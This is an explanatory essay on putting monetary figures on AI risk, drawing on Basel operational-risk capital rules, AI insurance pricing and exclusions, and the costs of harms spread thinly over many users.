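Basel II added operational risk to the capital rules. According to Risk.net's *Adios AMA*, supervisors had to decide in 2001 how the most sophisticated banks should model this risk, and they created the Advanced Measurement Approach to avoid favouring one method in a new field. Under the Basel Committee's *OPE30 Advanced Measurement Approaches*, a bank's capital requirement equalled the output of its internal system, once its supervisor had approved it. Other banks could use simpler rules, such as holding 15% of their average gross income. American regulators required the largest banks to use models.

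By 2016 the Basel Committee wanted to stop banks from using internal models to set their operational risk capital. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) cited the complexity of the models and the wide range of modelling practices, which made banks' figures hard to compare and eroded confidence in their capital ratios. *Finalising Basel III* (2017) added that some banks' operational risk capital had not covered their losses in the financial crisis, and that losses such as fines for misconduct are hard to predict with internal models. It also acknowledged that banks have an incentive to make their models produce low figures when those figures set their capital.

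Ames and colleagues complained of nearly the opposite, that approved American models gave very conservative results. The median share of operational risk in their sample of eight American banks was 24% in 2014, while 16 large banks in Europe, Australia and Canada averaged 13% in 2012. Both complaints can be right, because a model that relies on past losses will produce too low a capital figure before a new kind of loss and may produce too high a one afterwards.

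The replacement is a formula that every bank can calculate from its accounts:

capital = business indicator component × internal loss multiplier

The business indicator is a measure of income. According to the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, the component is 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that. The multiplier compares this amount with 15 times the bank's average yearly operational losses over the past ten years:

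multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (15 × average yearly loss ÷ component)^0.8)

A bank with a business indicator of €10 billion has a business indicator component of €1.47 billion. If its losses average €98 million a year, the multiplier is 1 and the bank must hold €1.47 billion. If one lawsuit then costs it €2 billion, the ten-year average rises to €298 million, the multiplier to 1.42 and the required capital to about €2.09 billion. Ten years later the lawsuit drops out of the average and the requirement falls again, whatever the bank has done in the meantime. The formula doesn't use probabilities or the tail of a loss distribution, so nobody has to estimate σ.

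National supervisors may also set the multiplier to 1 for every bank, so that past losses don't affect the calculation. ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* lists Australia, the EU and the UK among those that have chosen this, while Canada, Switzerland and Singapore include past losses. The EU's rule took effect in January 2025 and the UK's follows in January 2027. A&O Shearman's *EBA final report on amendments to ITS on internal model authorisations* (2025) confirms that EU law no longer allows internal models for this part of a bank's capital requirement. The UK regulator explained that losses are unusually heavy-tailed, that data are scarce, and that one unlikely event is generally a poor predictor of another. It also thought that old losses become less informative as a bank's business changes.

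With the multiplier at 1, capital depends on income alone. A bank with a business indicator of €2 billion must hold €270 million, whether it uses no AI or lets an unsupervised agent approve its loans. The Institute of Operational Risk, a professional body, objected that this option makes the framework a tax that grows with the firm's size.

### Were the models better than the formula?

Peters and colleagues think the Committee should have kept the models and standardised them. To test the formula, they simulated 1,000 years of losses for banks whose true risk and business indicator never changed. The capital the formula required could still more than double from one year to the next, and one bank could need more than twice as much as another with the same risk.

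This is a serious criticism of a rule meant to make banks comparable, but it has weaknesses. Peters and colleagues tested the version the Committee proposed in March 2016, which gave extra weight to losses above €10 million and still more to those above €100 million. The final version weights all losses equally and dampens their effect with an exponent of 0.8. The large swings also occurred mainly at the largest simulated bank, whose losses averaged at least €769 million a year on a business indicator of €2 billion. Few banks could survive losses that large for long. At the smallest bank, in the milder of the two tests, capital stayed within a few per cent of its long-run average. In countries that set the multiplier to 1, the swings disappear.

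Their broader point is harder to answer, because the formula does assume that two banks with the same income have similar risks unless their past losses differ. Some countries ignore even past losses. A bank that improves its controls this year gets no immediate credit. The models at least let analysts enter such information, though American supervisors seldom allowed it to reduce the result.

Banks have also kept many of the models. Risk.net's *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* reports that they would redeploy them for "Pillar 2", the rules under which supervisors examine each bank's own risks and can ask for capital above the minimum. In *Op risk managers say models will survive phase-out of AMA*, risk managers still see plenty of reason to invest in them. People who build models for a living may have an interest in defending them, but a model can be unsuitable as the sole basis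 for a legal minimum and still help a bank examine which losses could ruin it. If a model gives $500 million, $1 billion or $5 billion from the same records, its users learn that they don't know the size of their worst year, which is useful to know before they set a budget.

### Which conditions AI shares

AI losses have an even shorter history than bank losses did. The standard way to estimate a tail exponent uses only the largest 1% to 5% of losses, and it takes about 120 of these to distinguish an exponent of 0.9 from one of 1.1 with reasonable confidence. An analyst would therefore need between 2,400 and 12,000 recorded losses. The AI Incident Database had reached entry number 1,618 by the end of July 2026, and an entry doesn't have to involve a payment. The low exponents for cyber losses are a reason to suspect that AI losses are heavy-tailed too, but nobody can yet establish this from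 AI records.

Shared causes are probably a bigger problem for AI than for banks. Ames and colleagues give the example of careless mortgage lending before 2008, a widespread practice that led to many legal claims and so broke the Poisson distribution's assumption that claims are independent. This pattern is normal for software, because every copy of a model has the same flaws. Suppose a company expects 100 costly errors a year. If the errors are independent, a year with more than 150 will occur less than once in 100,000 years. If they all come from a flaw that has a one in ten chance of appearing each year and then causes 1,000 errors, the average is still 100, but about one year in ten has ten times that many. When many companies build on the same model, the flaw can hit them all in the same year.

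AI systems also change faster than banks do. The UK regulator doubted whether a bank's losses from nearly ten years ago were still relevant. An AI developer may replace its model several times within two years, and each replacement can remove old failures and introduce new ones. If a loss record were long enough to fit a distribution to, most of its losses would come from models the company no longer runs.

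Pooling data between companies would help with the short history but bring back the infection problem. If a shared database held 500 AI claims averaging $100,000 each, adding Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement would raise the average to about $3.1 million. A hospital that uses a chatbot to book appointments would then get a figure that depended almost entirely on a settlement over pirated books. Keeping the descriptions that ORX removes would let the hospital argue for leaving the settlement out, but companies may be reluctant to share those descriptions.

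In other respects, AI companies are better placed than banks were. A developer can run the same model through millions of conversations to see how often it fails, which a bank can't do with traders who might hide a loss, although tests can only predict so much. Exposure figures for AI also don't normally set a legal capital requirement, so companies have one less reason to keep them low.

The most useful difference is that a company can sometimes limit the size of a loss in advance. Suppose a chatbot can issue refunds of up to 500 without approval, and it wrongly issues about 5,000 a year that average 100 each. The expected loss is 500,000 a year. If the errors are independent, the 99.9% value at risk is at most about 550,000, and a few months of records are enough to estimate both figures. If a shared flaw causes many errors at once, a limit of 200 refunds a day still caps the direct loss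 at 100,000 a day until someone notices. The loss distribution approach works well for losses like these, but much less well for the lawsuits that could follow if the chatbot misinformed customers about their rights, because no software setting limits what a court can award.

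## What an insurance price says about AI risk

A company that cannot limit its legal losses with a software setting can pay an insurer to take on some of them. The premium gives some indication of the company's exposure, and it has an advantage over a consultant's estimate because an insurer that charges too little loses its own money. But the premium also depends on the terms of the contract, so a change in the premium alone doesn't show whether the risk has changed.

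### What goes into a premium

An insurer starts with the company's expected loss and subtracts what the policy's terms remove. The deductible is the part of each loss that the company pays itself, the limit is the most the insurer will pay, and exclusions are causes or types of loss for which it pays nothing. The insurer then adds the cost of capital, because it must hold money for years when claims are far above average. This cost is highest where there is accumulation risk, the risk that one cause produces many insured losses at once. A share of the premium also has to pay for expenses and profit:

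premium = (expected insured loss + cost of capital) ÷ (1 − share for expenses and profit)

Suppose a company faces three possible losses from its AI system. It buys a policy with a deductible of 1 million and a limit of 25 million for each event.

| Possible loss | Chance a year | Cost to the company | Expected loss | Insurer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice to customers | 10% | 2 million | 200,000 | 100,000 |
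| Leak of customers' data | 2% | 20 million | 400,000 | 380,000 |
| Lawsuit over AI-generated content | 1% | 100 million | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |
| Total | | | 1,600,000 | 730,000 |

The insurer expects to pay less than half of the company's expected loss. If it holds 4 million of capital against the policy and its investors want an 8% annual return, that capital costs 320,000 a year. Expected claims and the cost of capital together come to 1.05 million. If expenses and profit take 30% of the premium, the premium is 1.05 million ÷ 0.7, or 1.5 million.

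At the next renewal, the insurer excludes losses from AI-generated content. Without the lawsuit to worry about, it needs only 1 million of capital.

| Part of the premium | Before the exclusion | After the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected insured loss | 730,000 | 480,000 |
| Cost of capital | 320,000 | 80,000 |
| Expenses and profit | 450,000 | 240,000 |
| Premium | 1,500,000 | 800,000 |

The premium has fallen by 47%, but the AI system and the chances of all three losses have not changed. A manager who measured exposure by the premium would report a big improvement in a year when the company's position got worse, because it would now pay 100 million instead of 75 million if the lawsuit came.

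A higher deductible has a similar effect. With a deductible of 2 million, the insurer would expect to pay nothing for wrong advice, although the advice would be no better. The premium also leaves out harm to customers who never claim, as does the expected loss it is based on.

### Pricing from test results

For car or fire insurance, decades of claims supply the expected loss. AI has too few claims for that. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes using tests instead. Its corresponding author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, and the other contributors include people from insurers, universities and AI developers. The proposed formula is:

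premium = (severity × probability × usage × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The insurer can estimate severity from the costs of similar incidents without AI, since a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does. Red teams then look for the worst cases, such as the most sensitive data an agent will leak under pressure. To estimate probability, testers run the system on tasks like those it will face in use and count the failures. The insurer measures usage by the number of requests rather than by revenue, which is a poor guide to how much a company relies on AI. Ideally, the request count comes from the model provider's records. The remaining factors adjust for the system's design and safeguards, the sector it works in, and the chance of many claims from one cause.

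The paper calls the formula schematic, so the values in this example are invented. An agent handles a million requests a year, makes one costly error per 100,000 requests in tests, and each error costs 20,000. The expected loss is 200,000 a year. Good safeguards multiply it by 0.8, work in finance by 1.5, and accumulation by 1.25, which gives 300,000. With a profit margin of 20% of the premium, the premium is 375,000.

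A price calculated this way describes one system as it is now, while a table of past claims averages over many systems that may no longer exist. Even systems of similar ability can differ greatly in risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' models, with very different results.

However, errors in the tests also carry over into the price. A fivefold error in either direction, which was within the usual range for OpenAI's forecasts of failure rates, would put the right premium for this agent anywhere from 75,000 to about 1.9 million. The worst failure a red team finds is also only a lower bound on how badly the system can fail, rather than the upper bound the paper suggests.

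The accumulation factor multiplies the company's own expected loss, so a company that halves its error rate also halves its charge for accumulation. But a flaw in the underlying model, which thousands of other companies may share, could still cause it just as large a loss. Adding a separate charge for shared flaws would make more sense.

AIUC already sells a version of this approach. Fortune (2025) describes a package of technical standards, audits in which testers try to make agents leak data or act dangerously, and insurance priced according to how safe the system is.

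### Silent coverage, exclusions and dedicated policies

Most insurance for AI losses is silent coverage, which means that a policy may cover these losses because it neither includes nor excludes them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts silent coverage at over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. Insurers charge nothing extra for this cover, but they may have to pay claims on it. They may be underestimating those claims. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

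Insurers had the same trouble with hacking. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the NotPetya malware attack of 2017 drew attention to cyber losses hidden in ordinary policies, after which Lloyd's told insurers to cover such losses explicitly or exclude them. Insurers are mostly choosing to exclude AI losses.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard forms for American liability policies, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, while the other two remove only some of these (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the wording, because the broadest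 form excludes any injury or damage "arising out of" a trained model that can create content, including code. If an engineer asks a chatbot to check the design of a shelf and it later falls on a customer, lawyers could argue for years about whether the injury arose out of generative AI.

PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI damage from general liability policies, and that regulators approved more than 80% of such requests. S&P Global lists AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American among the insurers that have made similar requests. Insurers that get permission don't necessarily use it, and in July a lawyer told Jergler that insurers were still deciding how broad their exclusions would be. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's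 policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force.

Many customers may not have noticed the AI exclusions in their insurance policies. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, warns brokers that most of their clients haven't checked whether they are covered. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to underwriters, told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Kenneally would benefit if insurers wanted more evidence, but the ISO forms and the regulators' approvals also support this claim.

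A few insurers sell dedicated AI policies. Insurance Insider US's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd’s* gives a maximum limit of $8.5 million for American companies. Armilla AI (2026) raised its limit to $25 million in January, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was 30 times the largest of these limits. A $50 million limit would provide $1 per user for the example firm, which has 50 million users.

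Ordinary policies leave some AI losses uncovered, even without AI exclusions. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, finds that product liability insurance may pay when an AI system injures someone, but not when it discriminates against them or costs them money. Such insurance therefore wouldn't cover claims by a rejected job applicant or a customer like Moffatt, whose C$812.02 would be below most companies' deductibles anyway.

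### Which AI failures can insurers cover?

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers had taken a visible position in 461 of the 1,430 combinations. About 53% of these positions were explicit cover, 28% were silent and 20% were exclusions. These shares are consistent with the estimate that over 90% of exposure is silent, because the comparison gives a small start-up's policy the same weight as the general liability policies of a whole industry. Leung and colleagues also relied on what insurers advertise, and they acknowledge that the actual contracts would show less cover.

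They then applied six criteria for whether private insurers can cover a risk. The loss should happen by chance, and insurers should be able to estimate its probability and cost. Losses to different customers should be independent, and the possible loss should have an upper limit. The premium should be acceptable to both sides, and the customer should not cause the loss on purpose. The table gives their verdicts for five risks.

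| Risk | Chance | Can estimate | Independent | Bounded | Affordable | Not deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biased decisions | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Staff using AI without permission | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Company lying about its AI | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Failure of a widely used model | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |

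Insurers have never wanted to pay for deliberate lies, including a company's lies to investors about its AI. The new problem for them is the failure of a model that many companies use. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three providers account for over 80% of companies' use of such models.

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a limit of 25 million and a 1 in 200 chance a year of a claim for the full amount. The expected payment per policy is 125,000. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays 125 million in an average year and more than 300 million in only about one year in 500. Holding 300 million of capital at 8% costs 24,000 per policy. If all the claims come from one flaw in a shared model, the insurer usually pays nothing, but in one year in 200 it owes 25 billion. Holding that much capital costs 2 million per policy, 16 times the expected payment. Few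 customers would buy at that price, although the expected loss is the same.

The six "yes" verdicts for false answers look too generous. Leung and colleagues treat these losses as often independent, which is reasonable if each company's own data or instructions cause its chatbot's mistakes. But if the underlying model causes them, many companies' chatbots can make the same mistake at once, and the risk belongs in the last row. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers exclude failures of the underlying model for now, including false answers. A company whose policy has that exclusion might have to show that its own set-up caused the error, which is often impossible without detailed logs.

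Insurance coverage also doesn't match the record of incidents. Leung and colleagues report that a companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents found none caused by model drift, the gradual decline in a model's performance as the world changes, yet seven insurance products cover it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. The incident data may partly explain the mismatch, because a model that slowly gets worse at forecasting sales doesn't make the news. Still, the number of insurers willing to cover a failure is a poor measure of how common it is.

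### Do insurers make AI safer?

Supporters argue that insurance prevents harm as well as paying for it. An insurer has money at stake, so it has a reason to find out which safeguards work and to charge careless customers more. Critics worry about moral hazard, in which a company takes less care once an insurer bears its losses.

Suppose a safeguard in the worked example costs 150,000 a year and cuts the chance of a data leak from 2% to 1%. An uninsured company saves 200,000 a year on average, so the safeguard is worth buying. An insured company saves only 1% of its 1 million deductible, or 10,000, so it has little financial reason to buy it. But if the insurer checks the safeguard and lowers the premium by the 190,000 it expects to save, the insured company also saves 200,000 in total.

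*Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites several precedents. In 1894 American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment that was causing fires, and insurers later commonly required its mark. Car insurers set up an institute that publishes crash ratings, and manufacturers redesigned their vehicles to score better. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999. Malpractice insurers and American anaesthetists pooled claims to learn what was killing patients, and insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted the resulting practices. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s.

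These are real successes, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from insurers. Anaesthetists, for example, also got much better monitoring equipment in those decades. The effect of cyber insurance is also hard to isolate. In a German survey, insured businesses' losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy, but careful businesses may be more likely to buy insurance.

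*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* notes that before the 2008 financial crisis, insurers guaranteed mortgage investments they could not properly assess. The guarantees made the investments more attractive and helped to spread the damage. The article still argues that insurers should be involved, and that they should encourage good risk management instead of excluding AI.

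*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) tries to explain why insurers succeed in reducing harm in some cases and fail in others. Trout works for AIUC and is the corresponding author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, but the article discusses the failures at length. Insurance can reduce harm most where companies take too little care without it, for example because they are overconfident or racing competitors. Whether it does so depends on several conditions, which the table compares with the AI market in late 2026.

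| Condition | Insurers do more to prevent harm when | AI insurance in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of policies | Limits exceed about $100 million | Dedicated limits reach $50 million |
| Type of loss | Losses are rare and catastrophic | Insurers tend to exclude catastrophes |
| Law | Liability is clear and strict | Courts are still working it out |
| Technology | Risks change slowly | Models change within months |
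| Type of insurer | It is a specialist, or its customers own it | Several specialists, mostly new |
| Competition | Few insurers share the market | Several insurers are competing for a new market |

The legal condition matters because a liability insurer pays for its customers' liability, which is not the same as the harm they do. If a lawyer can keep an investigator's report on a data leak out of court, the insurer saves money but the leak does just as much harm. Trout cites research that found that cyber insurers helped customers do this, and that employment insurers coached companies more on avoiding lawsuits than on treating staff well. Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it took reasonable care, which leaves lawyers less to argue about and makes prevention a better investment.

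Inspections cost money, so insurers have more reason to inspect customers with large policies. An insurer that could lose $2 billion on one customer will send engineers, while one that could lose $1 million will probably rely on a questionnaire. When limits are small, insurers can also wait and see, selling cheap policies to collect claims data. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while cover for disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks made them more careful.

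On most of these conditions, the current AI market looks like the cases where insurance does little for safety. AIUC's audits are a promising exception, because a specialist that tests a system before insuring it does much of a good inspector's work. But its policies would have to be much larger to give it a strong financial reason to prevent catastrophes. Trout doubts that insurers will offer such policies unless governments require the leading AI developers to buy them.

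Withdrawing cover can also change how companies behave. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, sees insurance as something that should speed up the use of AI. Whether a slowdown is bad depends on which uses stop. A hospital loses something if a blanket exclusion leads it to give up a useful appointment system, but a company that abandons a dangerous agent may avoid harm. A blanket exclusion denies cover to both systems, whereas an insurer that based its prices on testing might charge more for the dangerous one.

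### Premiums, refusals and missing prices

A premium is a rough upper bound on what the insurer expects to pay in claims. If an insurer charges 1.5 million for a policy with a limit of 25 million and wants to make money, it can't think that a claim for the full amount has more than a 6% chance each year. The chance in the worked example was 1%, so the bound is loose. Trout puts typical premiums at 0.05–0.5% of the limit for cyber insurance and 0.3–3% for technology companies' professional liability. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects 6–10% for catastrophic AI risks, if insurers offer cover at all. Much of that price would be a charge for uncertainty, so a quote of 8% would not mean that the insurer expects a catastrophe about every twelve years.

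The price is not even an upper limit if the insurer is deliberately charging too little to win customers and collect data, so the error can go in either direction. Insurers have a respectable record with rare risks they have thought about. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, they priced nuclear power remarkably accurately by the 1970s with very little data. They did badly with risks they had not considered, such as terrorism on the scale of the September 11 attacks and the long business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic.

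Premiums are most useful for comparison. If one insurer tests two systems and quotes 300,000 for one and 600,000 for the other on identical terms, the difference is good evidence of their relative risk to the company, even if both prices are too high. Comparing this year's premium with last year's works only if the limit, deductible and exclusions are unchanged.

A refusal to insure is even weaker evidence of the size of a risk. In the example of 1,000 policies, independent claims were easy to insure and shared ones were nearly impossible, although the expected loss was 125,000 per policy in both cases. Insurers may also refuse because the customer could cause the loss deliberately, because the law is unclear, or because they have no staff who understand the technology. Leung and colleagues point out that some insurers sell cover for failures that others exclude. A company that is refused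 cover should ask why. If the insurer can't estimate the risk, the company should do more testing. If the insurer is worried that a failure would affect all its customers at once, the company should find out whether it could switch to another model.

If a risk has no premium, its entry in a risk register built from insurance prices is blank, and a spreadsheet will count it as zero when adding up the column. In the worked example, the total would omit the excluded lawsuit, although its expected loss of 1 million was larger than the other two combined. The company needs its own estimate for that risk, or at least the cost of a plausible scenario, because no insurer will share the loss.

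## Harms spread thinly over many people

When someone sues over a harm that insurance doesn't cover, the cost still appears in the company's accounts. Many harms never appear there, because each person loses too little to make a claim.

Suppose the example firm's AI product has a flaw that wastes ten minutes of every user's time each year. It might, for instance, send people looking for a menu option that doesn't exist. If an hour of their time is worth $20, the harm is:

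10/60 × $20 = $3.33 per user

$3.33 × 50 million users = about $167 million

Together, the users lose 8.3 million hours, roughly what 4,200 full-time workers work in a year. The $167 million exceeds the firm's highest fine ceiling of 140 million and is over 8% of its turnover. Yet nobody sues, no regulator imposes a fine, no insurer receives a claim, and the firm records nothing. If one user in 1,000 gave up on the product, the firm would lose 2 million in sales and probably wouldn't know why.

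The calculation assumes that a minute is worth the same however people lose it. If the flaw takes 1.6 seconds a day from each user, which also adds up to about ten minutes a year, hardly anyone loses time they could have used. If it takes all ten minutes at once, while someone is trying to check in for a flight, $3.33 may be far too low. But even a tenth of the total would be $17 million, and the firm's figure would still be zero.

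### Why the claims never arrive

Moffatt paid C$125 in tribunal fees to recover C$650.88 from Air Canada. Someone who has lost $3.33 would need more than ten minutes to fill in the form, so it would be sensible not to file a claim.

Many people never find out that they have lost anything. In December 2025 Consumer Reports, a product-testing group, and Groundwork Collaborative, a campaign group, published an investigation of Instacart, an American grocery delivery service whose AI software was testing different prices. About 400 volunteers looked up the same goods from the same shops at the same time and found that the price of one item could vary by as much as 23%. A single shopper couldn't have noticed this, because each shopper sees only one price. Instacart ended the tests later that month. Some shoppers presumably paid less because of the tests, so it would be hard to work out what the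 others lost even with complete records.

People who suspect a loss still have to prove what caused it. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software helps employers screen applicants, after more than 100 unsuccessful job applications. He alleged discrimination by age, race and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday, which denies discriminating, told the court that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

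Suppose a biased screening tool lowers each applicant's chance of a job from 2% to 1.5%. Out of 1,000 applicants, 15 get jobs instead of 20. Five people have missed out on a job because of the tool, but none of the 985 rejected applicants can show that they are among the five.

Lawyers can make small claims worth pursuing by combining them. In 2025 Apple settled a class action for $95 million. The plaintiffs alleged that its Siri assistant had recorded people who had not activated it, which Apple denied. The settlement offered at most $20 per device, and hardly anyone would have sued individually for that amount.

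Many companies' terms of use block class actions by requiring customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, one customer at a time. OpenAI's terms for American consumers have included such a clause. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court allowed companies to enforce these clauses even where state law treated them as unfair. The customers in that case objected to a charge of $30.22. Justice Breyer, dissenting, quoted an earlier judge's remark that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30" to argue that people with such small claims are unlikely to pursue them individually.

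Some lawyers have responded by filing thousands of arbitrations at once, because the company usually has to pay most of the fees. In 2020 a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate individually with about 5,000 couriers, which meant about $9.5 million in fees. The tactic suits couriers with substantial wage claims. But if 5,000 of the example firm's users all won, they would collect less than $17,000 in total, so a lawyer would be relying entirely on the threat of fees.

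American federal courts also require each claimant to have standing, which means a concrete harm of their own. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency's software had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them recover damages because the agency had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 lacked standing to claim damages, although their files contained the same false alert. Ten wasted minutes might count as a concrete harm, since a federal appeals court accepted in 2023 that a single unwanted text message did.

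A public authority can avoid most of these obstacles. California's attorney general didn't need to find 50 million willing claimants to sue OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. But an attorney general has a limited staff and is unlikely to prioritize a flaw that wastes ten minutes of each person's time.

### Harms with no individual victim

Sometimes the harm is to something that many people share. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data between computers, stopped rewarding people who report security flaws because they had received too many worthless reports, many written with AI. The maintainers lost hours reading these reports, and everyone who relies on curl is worse off because outsiders have less incentive to find its flaws. The reports came from different people using different models, so no AI developer caused enough of the problem to be worth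 suing.

Harm to the quality of public information is even harder to trace to particular victims. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 of AI assistants' answers to news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. That figure describes the products of mid-2025, and many readers would have suffered no harm. Someone who is misled about a distant election loses no money. But if enough people are misled, or stop believing accurate reports after seeing so many false ones, elections and public debate may get worse for everyone, including people who have never used an AI assistant.

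### Whose money, and why money at all?

Critics of exposure figures often conflate the objection that these figures are too narrow, because they count only the money the firm could lose, with the objection that some harms should not be expressed in money at all.

A company criticized for counting only its own losses can also estimate the loss to society. For the ten-minute flaw, two lines of arithmetic raise the estimated loss from zero to $167 million. The same method applies to biased hiring and lost public trust, though the estimate is rougher for hiring and rougher still for trust.

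The objection to pricing would remain even if the company measured every user's loss perfectly. It has a long history outside AI, mostly in arguments over pollution and safety rules. Sociologists call the practice at issue commensuration. *Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) defines it as comparing different things according to a common metric, and treats it as a form of power. Whoever chooses the metric also decides which differences count, and anything the metric doesn't capture is easy to ignore.

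People may have a lot at stake in calling something incommensurable, meaning that its value can't be measured on a common scale such as money. Espeland's book *The Struggle for Water* (1998) describes a proposed dam in Arizona that would have flooded much of a Yavapai reservation. Officials could estimate fair compensation for the land, but the Yavapai answered that it was not for sale. They saw the land as part of who they were, so a better offer would not have addressed their objection.

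Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002), in *Pricing the Priceless*, direct the objection at cost-benefit analysis, in which a government adds up a rule's costs and benefits in dollars. Their argument about deaths has four steps:

1. To compare benefits with costs, an analyst needs a price for every benefit, including each death that a rule prevents.
2. Human life is not a commodity. Nobody can buy the right to kill someone, and no sum could compensate a person for dying, so the value of a life is infinite or immeasurable.
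3. A millionth of an infinite or immeasurable value is still infinite or immeasurable.
4. A price for a small risk of death, such as $6.30 for one chance in a million, therefore fails to measure what is at stake.

They also have arguments that don't depend on infinite values. Skiing for a day, doing construction work for a day and drinking about 20 litres of water containing arsenic at the old American legal limit each carry a risk of death somewhat below one in a million. Most people would still want the government to deal with the water first, because nobody chose to drink arsenic.

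People also want different things as citizens and as consumers. The philosopher Mark Sagoff found that his students opposed a ski resort in a nearby wilderness but planned to ski there if someone built it. Similarly, a person might use an AI assistant for the news every morning and still vote for strict rules on its accuracy. An analyst who looked only at the person's use of the assistant would conclude that they don't much care about accuracy.

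### The value of a statistical life

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that the price is for a risk, not a life. Economists, most prominently W. Kip Viscusi, have studied how much more employers pay for dangerous jobs. In "Your Money or Your Life", a review in *The New Republic* of a later book by the same two critics, the law professor Cass Sunstein gives the arithmetic. If workers earn $61 a year more for accepting an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal accident, 100,000 such workers receive $6.1 million, and on average one of them dies. The $6.1 million is the value of a statistical life. American agencies have since raised their figures, and the Department of Transportation used $13.7 million for 2024.

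Suppose another flaw makes the example firm's product give bad medical advice, which adds one in ten million to each user's chance of dying that year. On average, the flaw kills five of the 50 million users. Several hundred thousand users would die in an ordinary year, so nobody would notice five more, and the families would have little hope of proving the cause. Valuing a statistical life at $13.7 million prices this otherwise unrecorded harm at $1.37 per user, or $68.5 million in total.

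The reply refutes the complaint that analysts are selling lives, but it also exposes a weakness in the third step of the argument. If a one-in-a-million risk of death were infinitely bad, nobody would cross a road to buy a coffee. Calling a harm immeasurable is easier to defend than calling it infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes incommensurable values as those that cannot be reduced to a common measure, and it treats incomparability as a separate topic. A person can sensibly judge that safe drinking water matters more than cheap skiing without believing that either has a price.

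Sunstein also argues that governments put a value on risks whether or not they admit it. No regulator tries to remove all carbon monoxide from the air, since that would mean giving up most cars, so every limit implies that some further deaths would cost too much to prevent. Sunstein imagines a stricter arsenic limit that costs $900 million a year and prevents at most five deaths, or at least $180 million per death prevented. A regulator who refuses to do that division still has to choose a limit, just as an AI developer who refuses to do a similar calculation still has to decide whether to test a medical chatbot for another three months.

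This is a good answer to the view that refusing to use prices avoids the trade-off, but it doesn't establish that money is the right way to describe the choice. A regulator can compare $900 million with five lives directly, and putting a price on each life only adds a rule for deciding other cases the same way.

Sunstein values that consistency because studies had found the government spending $100,000 to save a life under one rule and tens of millions under another. Heinzerling and Ackerman dispute the evidence. They reprint part of a widely cited table, in which pollution controls at paper mills cost up to $99 billion for each year of life saved, and point out that the government never proposed any of the controls in that part. Sunstein also notes that prices can lead to more protection. For example, cost-benefit studies strongly supported removing lead from petrol.

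Cost-benefit analysts count gains and losses to everyone, so they too would reject a company's exposure figure of zero for the ten-minute flaw. In *Pricing Lives* (2018), Viscusi urges companies to use the regulators' value of a statistical life in decisions about product safety. American courts usually award less than that for a death, so a company that followed his advice would count more than it expected to pay.

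Companies have a reason to avoid pricing flaws this way. In earlier experiments, Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish a company more heavily if it had weighed the cost of safety against the lives at risk. If a company wrote "$68.5 million" beside the medical flaw and then left the flaw alone, the families' lawyers could use that document against it.

### Ten minutes against five deaths

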